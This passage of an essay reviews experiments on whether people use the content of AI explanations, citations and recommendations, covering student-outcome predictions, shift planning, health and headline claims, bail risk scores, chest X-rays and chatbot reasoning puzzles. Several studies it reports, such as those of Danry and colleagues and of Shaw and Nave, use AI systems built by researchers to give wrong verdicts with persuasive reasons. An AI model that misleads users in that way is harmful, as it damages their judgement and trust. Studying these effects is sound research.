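People took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none, or roughly 16 seconds instead of four in the researchers' model. The example they print has about 270 words and would take most people about a minute to read. If the other explanations were of similar length, the typical reader skimmed them.

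Skimming did not make people's answers worse. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people took longer over harder cases. A short time does not show carelessness, because the case may have been easy, and someone can take in the one fact that matters from a bar chart in three seconds. A long time may only mean that the case was difficult or the text long. Reading time limits how much a person can have read, but it does not show whether what they read affected their choice.

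### Text, charts and changes of mind

Better evidence comes from the cases where the AI contradicted a person's first choice. People switched to the AI's answer in 42.9% of them. Text, bar charts and highlighting all showed which facts had influenced the AI's answer, but only text and bar charts made people significantly more likely to switch than they were with no explanation.

Spillner and colleagues write that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch with text and 4.9 times as likely with a chart. These figures are odds ratios, which are larger than the increase in the share of people who switched. The odds of switching are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Suppose that 30% of people switch without an explanation. The odds are then 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 6.5 gives odds of 2.8, which means that 74% of people switch. That would be a large effect, with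 about two and a half times as many people switching.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 21.7 for text and from 1.2 to 20.7 for charts. The estimate for highlighting is 1.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4, so a moderate effect is possible there too. The text estimate of 6.5 applies to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the model gives about 1.8 (6.54 × 0.28).

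These differences are not a clear case of pull, because format may not be their only cause. The team tested highlighting and no explanation in a first round, then text and charts in a second round with different participants. It also changed the AI between rounds, from scripted predictions to a working model with the same accuracy. The texts also had extra content, because ChatGPT wrote them from the same list of important facts and added possible reasons for each. One text suggests that low unemployment might have helped a student find part-time work. Readers might have found such reasons convincing. That would be content use, even if the reasons were guesses.

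### Switching when the AI is right and when it is wrong

If explanations help people judge the AI, people should switch to its answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Overall, they switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong.

Explanations need not have caused this gap. People had the student's data in front of them, and someone who has misjudged a case may already feel less sure of it. She would then give way more easily when the AI is right, even if she never looks at its reasons. To credit the explanations, one would want to see a wider gap with them than without them. Spillner and colleagues report switch rates for some of the groups:

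| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | 48% | 34% |
| **Text, no experience of AI** | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| **Text, experience of AI** | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| **Bar chart, experience of AI** | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text persuaded people without AI experience about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Among experienced people, charts persuaded slightly more often when the AI was wrong. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and some of the groups may be small, but no format in the table appears to have helped people tell good predictions from bad ones. Final answers were right 72.3% of the time, up from 65.5% for first choices, while a person who always copied the AI would have scored 73%.

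People who followed a wrong prediction may still have used the explanation. An AI that predicts wrongly can give a plausible account of the facts it relied on, and a careful reader might find that account convincing and switch to the wrong answer because of its content. A person who never reads explanations and always trusts the AI, meanwhile, will be right whenever the AI is. Whether people decided well therefore doesn't show whether they used the content. Spillner and colleagues could not tell whether people had used it, because they changed only the format, apart from the one hidden instruction. They ask at the end whether the presence of an explanation, its format or its content had informed people's choices.

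As with bees, private information affected whether people followed the signal. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. The researchers suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought through. A two-step design may therefore make people more resistant to the AI than showing them its answer at once would.

### Following the eyes of shift planners

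Eye tracking can show where people look, which reading times cannot. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used it with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). A prototype system suggested changes to a monthly shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people were on duty. Each participant accepted or declined 12 suggestions one by one, six with a short explanation underneath and six without, in varying order.

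| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of looking time on the advice panel (median)** | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| **Share of looking time on the shift plan (median)** | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| **Suggestions accepted, out of six (average)** | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| **Confidence in the decisions, out of seven (average)** | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Only the two changes in looking time were significant. In interviews, most participants who engaged with the explanations called them useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but participants' decisions do not show this. Three of the 16 had not noticed the explanations.

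Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations worked as placebic ones do. People looked less at the plan and more at the advice, as if the explanation had reassured them that they didn't need to check for themselves. That is possible, but the eye-tracking data do not prove it. The team measured looking time for the whole advice panel, which contained more text when there were explanations, so people would have looked at it longer even if they had read every word critically. A placebic effect on acceptance should also have led people to accept more suggestions, but the number they accepted hardly changed.

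Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Individual totals varied widely, and half the participants accepted at least five of the six suggestions when no explanation was given, which left little room for explanations to increase acceptance.

The totals could also miss some cases in which people used what an explanation said. Suppose a ward manager accepts one change because she reads that it would reduce overstaffing, and declines another because she finds the reason given for it weak. If she would have decided the opposite in both cases without the explanations, they changed two of her six decisions but left her total the same.

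## AI answers that come with reasons and sources

A chatbot that answers a factual question usually gives reasons for its answer, often with links to sources. A user can accept the answer without reading the rest, judge it by the reasons, or open the sources and decide for herself.

The reasons an AI gives for an answer are meant to show that it is correct, but they may not describe how the system arrived at it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual processing and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and the answer it supports can be wrong.

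### What reasons add to a verdict

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, used a two-step design to compare verdicts with and without reasons. They asked 300 people to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), showed them an AI's verdict on each, and let them change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw an implausible reason, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion, or mention cats when the statement was about humans. A third saw a plausible reason written by ChatGPT. Averaged over the ten statements, the results were:

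| | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides or took a side |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | 58% | 24% |
| **Implausible reason** | 60% | 25% |
| **Plausible reason** | 69% | 35% |

Implausible reasons moved hardly more people than no reasons did, so merely having a reason made little difference here. Plausible reasons moved more people, which is evidence that people used what the reasons said. But the verdict alone moved 58% of people. No group rated the statements twice without seeing the AI's output, so some of that 58% may have changed their ratings simply because they had second thoughts.

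People who used the AI's reasons could still be misled by them. The AI was wrong about five statements. On three of these, each group's average rating was on the correct side at first. Plausible reasons moved the average to the wrong side on all three, implausible reasons did so on one, and verdicts without reasons did so on none.

Verdicts also had a larger effect than reasons in an experiment reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The 1,192 participants rated headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict with or without a reason, and could then revise their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points,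 so the verdict accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

The researchers also classified each reason as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, and invalid otherwise. Invalid misleading reasons did less than valid ones to make people believe false headlines (p = 0.02), so some readers must have noticed whether the argument worked. For true headlines, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Each headline had only one misleading reason, so the valid and invalid reasons concerned different headlines, which may explain part of the result. Some of the truth labels may also be unreliable. One of the printed trivia examples presents the true claim that a plane's black box is bright orange as deceptive.

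In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance instead of belief. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when it had no explanation. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, a contradictory one should have increased reliance too. The evidence is thin because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers also did not compare otherwise identical explanations with and without contradictions, so differences between the questions may have affected reliance.

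### Longer answers and more confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how much people believe an answer. In one experiment, 179 people each saw an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest answers gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

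People gave higher confidence estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired right and wrong answers at random and calculated how often the right one received the higher estimate. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference.

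Longer explanations also contained more reasons, so their effect may not have come from length alone. Most participants lacked the knowledge to catch a mistake. When they rejected the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose their own, their answer was right 33% of the time, while the AI's was right 39% of the time.

The wording of the answers provides clearer evidence that people use what an answer says. People thought an answer was least likely to be right when it began "I am not sure", more likely when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most likely when it began "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the probability the model gave its own answer. When they analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched that probability, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the AI's usual explanations. Users can evidently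 act on a statement of confidence, but it helps them only if it is accurate.

### More correct decisions without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and an AI's verdict. The verdict was right in 75% of the listings the researchers had chosen. Half the participants also saw the AI's reasons.

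| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was right** | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| **Overrode the AI when it was wrong** | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was significant (p = 0.007), and Mishra and colleagues do not conclude from it that the reasons improved people's judgement. The second row also means that people followed wrong advice 60.0% of the time without reasons and 62.3% with them. Following therefore rose by 2.3 percentage points when the AI was wrong, compared with 4.7 when it was right. The gap between these two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.387). The AI was also wrong in only a quarter of cases, so an increase in following was harder to detect in those cases.

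People still made more correct decisions with reasons:

share of correct decisions = 0.75 × share who followed right advice + 0.25 × share who overrode wrong advice

This gives 62.4% correct decisions without reasons and 65.4% with them. A person who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, people with the same rates of following and overriding would have scored 47.5% without reasons and 46.9% with them.

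The researchers did not record a first choice, so the figures cannot show how many people changed their minds.

The experiment also compared participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict with participants who also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one based on the technical details alone. When these two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0%, compared with 70.8% for those who didn't) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the two disagreed, seeing them hardly changed either rate.

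Simply seeing two extra verdicts should have had a similar effect in both cases, so people seem to have used the content of the verdicts. This did not help them, because the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement between independent appraisers is normally a good sign, but both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

### Citations that few people open

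If people used citations for their content, irrelevant ones should raise trust in an answer very little. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations to pages from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it.

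Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures only weakly support this. In their statistical model, citations raise trust by 0.394 points and randomness lowers it by 0.268, so random citations raise it by only 0.126. Individual ratings varied so widely that a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that relevant citations raise trust.

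The lower trust in answers with random citations is weak evidence that participants used the citations' content, because few could have known that the citations were irrelevant. They checked a citation, by moving the mouse over it, in only 9.8% of the answers that had any. In the other answers, relevant and random citations looked the same. The checked answers could account for the whole difference only if discovering a random citation lowered trust by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations had an average rating of 7.55, less than a point below cited answers in general. People who had checked a random citation also did not trust later answers less.

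The difference may instead come from the participants. Each person saw only one kind of citation, and the analysis treats the ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. This makes chance differences between the groups look more significant than they are. The experiment also measured only stated trust, not what people did.

People seem to open citations even less often in everyday use. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. Their Google searches produced 12,593 AI summaries, 88% of which cited at least three sources. Users clicked on a cited link in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

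Google objected that the research used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The click rate is approximate because Pew Research Center had to repeat the searches in April to recover the summaries, which may have changed by then, and it recorded at most three cited links for each. But these problems seem unlikely to hide widespread clicking. The low rate shows that people seldom went from a summary to the pages it cited, but not that they trusted the summaries blindly, since someone who only wants to know a film's running time has little reason to check it.

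Sources can still affect decisions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as one would expect if people had read them. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on the sources only 22–28% of the time. They suggest the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from what the pages said. Credibility could explain the greater reliance on right answers, but credible-looking links should also have made wrong answers more convincing. Those who clicked may account for the drop in reliance on wrong answers, or the links may have prompted people to think harder.

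### Evidence in the same window

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents, which participants could open in the same window. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and the third saw text that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

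For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers first planned to ask whether the claim was true or false, but people in early trials often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's output. The researchers chose the final question to get participants to evaluate the AI, so the results do not show how much attention people would pay to the verdict unprompted.

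The researchers recorded which option people chose and which documents they opened. Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Reading the documents may have helped participants judge the verdicts well, but the experiment cannot show this because every group had access to the documents. The experiment also used only eight claims, and the AI's mistakes may have been easy to doubt.

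The other main results are self-reported. Participants said they had based 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence, 51.8% on the explanation and 41.1% on the verdict, and they could name more than one per decision. These reports need some caution, because the group whose "explanation" only restated the verdict and the percentage still said it had used this text in 34% of decisions.

People who trusted the system more followed its verdict more often (r = 0.425) and said they used the evidence less often (r = −0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in following the verdict and 8% in reported use of evidence. The first correlation compares a questionnaire with recorded choices, while the second compares two self-reports. Participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they thought the verdicts had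 matched the documents.

The paper also gives a negative correlation between trust and following the verdict within each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation overall. The negative signs are probably an error, because the paper's regression and written conclusions both support a positive correlation. Sun's thesis reprints the same study, so it is not a second test.

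Sergeeva and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's trust in the AI and how far they changed their ratings. It averaged about 0.30 when the AI gave only a verdict and 0.16 when it gave a plausible reason. The researchers suggest that people judge a plausible reason on its merits but rely on the system's reputation when the reason is poor or missing.

Evidence can also leave people too confident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people who saw retrieved passages of evidence were more confident in both their right and their wrong judgements than people who saw an AI's explanations. According to Kim and colleagues, each group had only 16 people, so this result is tentative.

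### What checking costs

People may use reasons and evidence only when checking them is worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. In their experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check.

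In a simplified form, a person checks an answer if both of these hold:

effort of checking < effort of doing the task alone

effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake

If a user thinks the AI is wrong one time in ten, and a mistake would waste 20 minutes of her time, checking is worth at most two minutes. If she thinks it is wrong one time in a hundred, checking is worth at most 12 seconds. This would explain why people who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less.

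The account also predicts that people will open evidence more often when it is easier to reach:

| Setting | Form of the evidence | How often people opened or inspected it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI summaries | links to other sites | 1% of visits |
| Chatbot answering people's own questions | numbers that revealed a web address | 9.8% of answers |
| Fictional chatbot answering difficult questions | links to other sites | 22–28% of the time |
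| AI fact-checker | documents in the same window | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |

The pattern fits, but these settings differ in much more than effort. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were paid to evaluate an AI, while most Google users were not trying to evaluate anything. A stricter test would give everyone the same task and documents, but put the documents in the window for half the participants and behind links for the rest.

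The fact-checking experiment randomly assigned people to groups with or without real explanations. In the group without them, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so people who had read them may have seen less need to open the documents. The groups with real explanations did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often than the group without them.

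If the account is right, people should also check more when the stakes are higher. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people clicked on sources only about 7% of the time, even though the questions were about health. This is only weak evidence against the account, because a wrong answer in an experiment does not harm anyone's health.

The account may also explain which flaws people notice. Readers can spot a contradiction, an argument that does not support its conclusion, or an irrelevant remark about cats just by reading the explanation. Explanations with such flaws were less persuasive in several of these experiments. But to find a false statement in a coherent explanation, readers have to know the facts already or look them up.

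The used-car experiment fits this too. An explanation might mention a car's low mileage, but a buyer still has to know what such a car is worth. Mishra and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who similarly argue that explanations are most useful when they let a person check the answer. In a maze, for example, a person can trace the suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall.

The buyer might instead have missed the AI's mistakes because she did not know enough about cars to catch them, however hard she tried. One could say that checking would have taken her a great deal of effort, but then the account could explain almost any failure after the fact. To test it, researchers have to vary the effort of checking separately from what people know, as the maze experiments did.

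## AI recommendations to judges, doctors and chatbot users

In the experiments on health claims and headlines, an AI's verdict changed people's minds more than the reasons given for it. Those participants had little at stake, but judges and doctors also receive computer-generated recommendations, and a mistake by a judge or doctor can keep someone in jail unnecessarily or leave an illness untreated. A recommendation makes their decisions more accurate only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes.

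### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

When the police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail, which the judge can reject.

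Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial of the PSA. The judge saw the ratings and the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, so the two groups of cases were otherwise alike on average. If the judge had chosen when to look, they might have looked mainly in difficult cases, and that difficulty could have explained any difference in decisions. The same judge decided both groups, so a difference cannot come from one judge being harsher than another.

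The formula produced a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could also count how often the judge agreed with advice they had not seen. Their counts give these figures:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 943 | 948 |
| **Decision matched the recommendation** | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| **Set cash bail, all cases** | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| **Set cash bail when the PSA recommended it** | 43.3% | 51.6% |
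| **Set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond** | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it, so most of the agreement in the second column isn't evidence that the PSA influenced the judge. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), or about one decision in 18. If seeing it never led the judge to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have agreed with, it changed the decision in just under a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

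The rate of cash bail changed in opposite directions in the last two rows, so the nearly unchanged overall rate does not show that the PSA had no effect. If seeing any risk assessment had simply made the judge more cautious, cash bail would have become more common in both rows. The judge's response depended on which option the PSA recommended, which suggests content use.

The evidence for this is inconclusive. Taken alone, the fall in the last row could be due to chance. The trial also randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation, not which option it recommended, so the PSA might have prompted the judge to look harder at each person's criminal history and reach the formula's conclusion independently. The judge saw the risk ratings and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

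### Did the judge's decisions become more accurate?

A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then offends, or by setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended. The second mistake cannot be detected in any single case, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation gets around this problem. On average, the two groups contain the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases more people who don't offend in one group, then fewer such people in that group must have received cash bail. The unknown totals cancel out, which leaves:

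change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not offend

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge releases 750 in each. Without the PSA, 190 of those released offend and 560 do not. With it, 180 offend and 570 do not. The error rate therefore falls by 1 + 1 = 2 percentage points, even though nobody knows how many of the 250 people given cash bail in each group would have offended.

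In the real trial, the judge moved towards the PSA's recommendation, but the PSA made no significant difference to the error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

A likely reason is that the recommendation was no better than the judge's own decision. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe what would have happened if the PSA had made every decision, so they calculated the range of possible results. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, so it was reasonable for the judge to reject much of its advice. Llama 3, an openly available AI model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judge.

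These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and another judge might respond differently. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant change in accuracy for either group. But the small effect on decisions seems typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on such tools and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

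### Radiologists who read the same X-rays twice

The judge had little to gain from a score less accurate than their own decisions, but in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the AI was more accurate than most of the people it advised. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, produced its own probabilities. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of both against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

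Some radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI. Thirty-three read 60 patients' X-rays under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They waited at least two weeks before reading the same patient's X-rays again. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 read different patients' X-rays in each condition.

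By the specialists' standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made their estimates 4% more accurate.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

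The radiologists used the content of the AI's predictions. They lowered their estimates of the probability of an abnormality when the AI was confident there was none, and raised them on average when the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%. The mere presence of an AI would not explain these opposite changes. Ignorance of the AI's quality does not explain the lack of improvement. The researchers told the radiologists how well the AI performed and showed them 50 examples, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

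### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues used the repeated readings to estimate how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. Their best-fitting model, in simplified form, is:

log-odds of the final estimate = 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. If everything in the prediction were new to the radiologist, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the abnormality is present. The odds should become even, which is a probability of 50%. With the weights in the model, the radiologist reaches only 30%.

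But the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray. The prediction may be high because of a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. In that case the right answer might still be 20%, and even the small move to 30% is too large. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own.

If radiologists' only error had been to give the AI too little weight, its advice would still have helped them, because they would have adjusted their estimates in the right direction, though not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can lead them to adjust in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although ideally combining the AI's prediction with their own assessment would have lowered them.

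The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and it relies on assumptions about how well a radiologist's stated probabilities capture what she saw. The finding that the AI helped in some cases and did harm in others does not depend on the model. The researchers conclude that it would be better to assign most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

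Doctors may respond differently in daily practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined hospital scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery usually caused by a clot. Disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The researchers cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or had begun to defer to it. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice, the radiologists and the AI both reported none in 54% of follow-up scans. This does not establish who was right, because the radiologists may have been wrong the first time or the clot may have cleared before the follow-up.

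### A chatbot that is secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied what an AI recommended. They used seven problems that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

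In the first experiment, 121 people solved the problems alone, while 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short rationale. People could ignore the chatbot or reject its answer.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
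|---|---|---|---|
| **Consulted the chatbot** | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| **Adopted its answer after consulting it** | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| **Answered correctly, all questions** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, people gave its answer four times out of five. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have made the same mistake without it. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people find tempting on these problems.

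The last row gives a better estimate because it compares randomly assigned groups. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference on the other questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people consulted it (14.3 / 0.528). So for every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they gave that answer about 80 times, but consulting it reduced the number of correct answers by only about 27. By the same calculation, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points where people consulted it.

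These large effects are clear evidence that people used the content of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot looked the same whether its answer was right or wrong, and people's own answers changed with the chatbot's. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their data show adoption more clearly than lack of scrutiny. They classify a person as having surrendered if she consults the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and adopts it. This would include someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing, but not someone who copied a right answer without reading anything. Every version of the chatbot gave a rationale with its answer, so the experiment also cannot show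 how much the rationale contributed to adoption.

### Payment and feedback

Another of their experiments tested whether payment and immediate feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This time everyone could use the chatbot on all but one question.

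| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejected a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot** | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| **Adopted a right answer after consulting the chatbot** | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| **Answered correctly, chatbot right** | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| **Answered correctly, chatbot wrong** | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| **Answered correctly, no chatbot available** | 42.4% | 64.2% |

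Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Adoption of right answers also rose slightly, so people became more selective about which answers they relied on.

However, payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the problems alone, and someone who has found the right answer can more easily see that the chatbot's is wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy, compared with answering alone, by 11.7 points without payment and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss.

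The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Feedback could matter a great deal, because a person who learns that she has just copied a wrong answer has reason to doubt the next one. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that learning the correct answer after each case helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. In everyday life, chatbot users seldom learn the correct answer so quickly.

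In a separate test by Shaw and Nave, time pressure made people less accurate but did not clearly affect how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

### Ignored advice and unchecked advice

A recommendation can fail because people give it too little weight, or because they adopt it whether or not it is right. These failures need different remedies. If radiologists underuse a good AI, making it more accurate will help little until they learn to combine its evidence with their own. If users copy whatever a chatbot answers, their accuracy rises and falls with the chatbot's.

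| | Effect of the recommendation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 points | no significant change |
| **Radiologists** | gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3% | no average change, with gains in some cases and losses in others |
| **Chatbot users** | adopted 93% of right and 80% of wrong answers they looked up | rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right, fell by 14 when it was wrong |

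A forager that follows a dance and then flies to her old site resembles a judge who grants a signature bond even though the PSA recommends cash bail. Both receive the content, but it does not determine what they do. A chatbot user who copies a wrong answer lets the content determine her action completely, without using the grounds for the answer, which might have shown her that it was wrong. She is more like the recruits that Riley's team carried to another field, which flew the direction and distance indicated by the dance and ended up where there was no food.

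It is not always a mistake to reject a recommendation or to copy one. The judge did well to reject much of the PSA's advice, and copying a chatbot's answers would be a good policy if they were nearly always right. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants could not have known this in advance.

People can also benefit from advice without making the best use of it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which combines the results of many experiments, found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

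### Does the receiver's own knowledge explain the difference?

The courtroom, X-ray and chatbot results could differ because experts trust their own judgement while other people defer, or because the experiments differed in other ways. Clinicians interviewed for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) expected junior colleagues to be less confident about overruling an AI, which fits the first explanation. But the chatbot users chose to ask for an answer, while the judge received a recommendation without asking. The chatbot also gave a definite answer with a rationale, whereas the radiologists saw only a probability.

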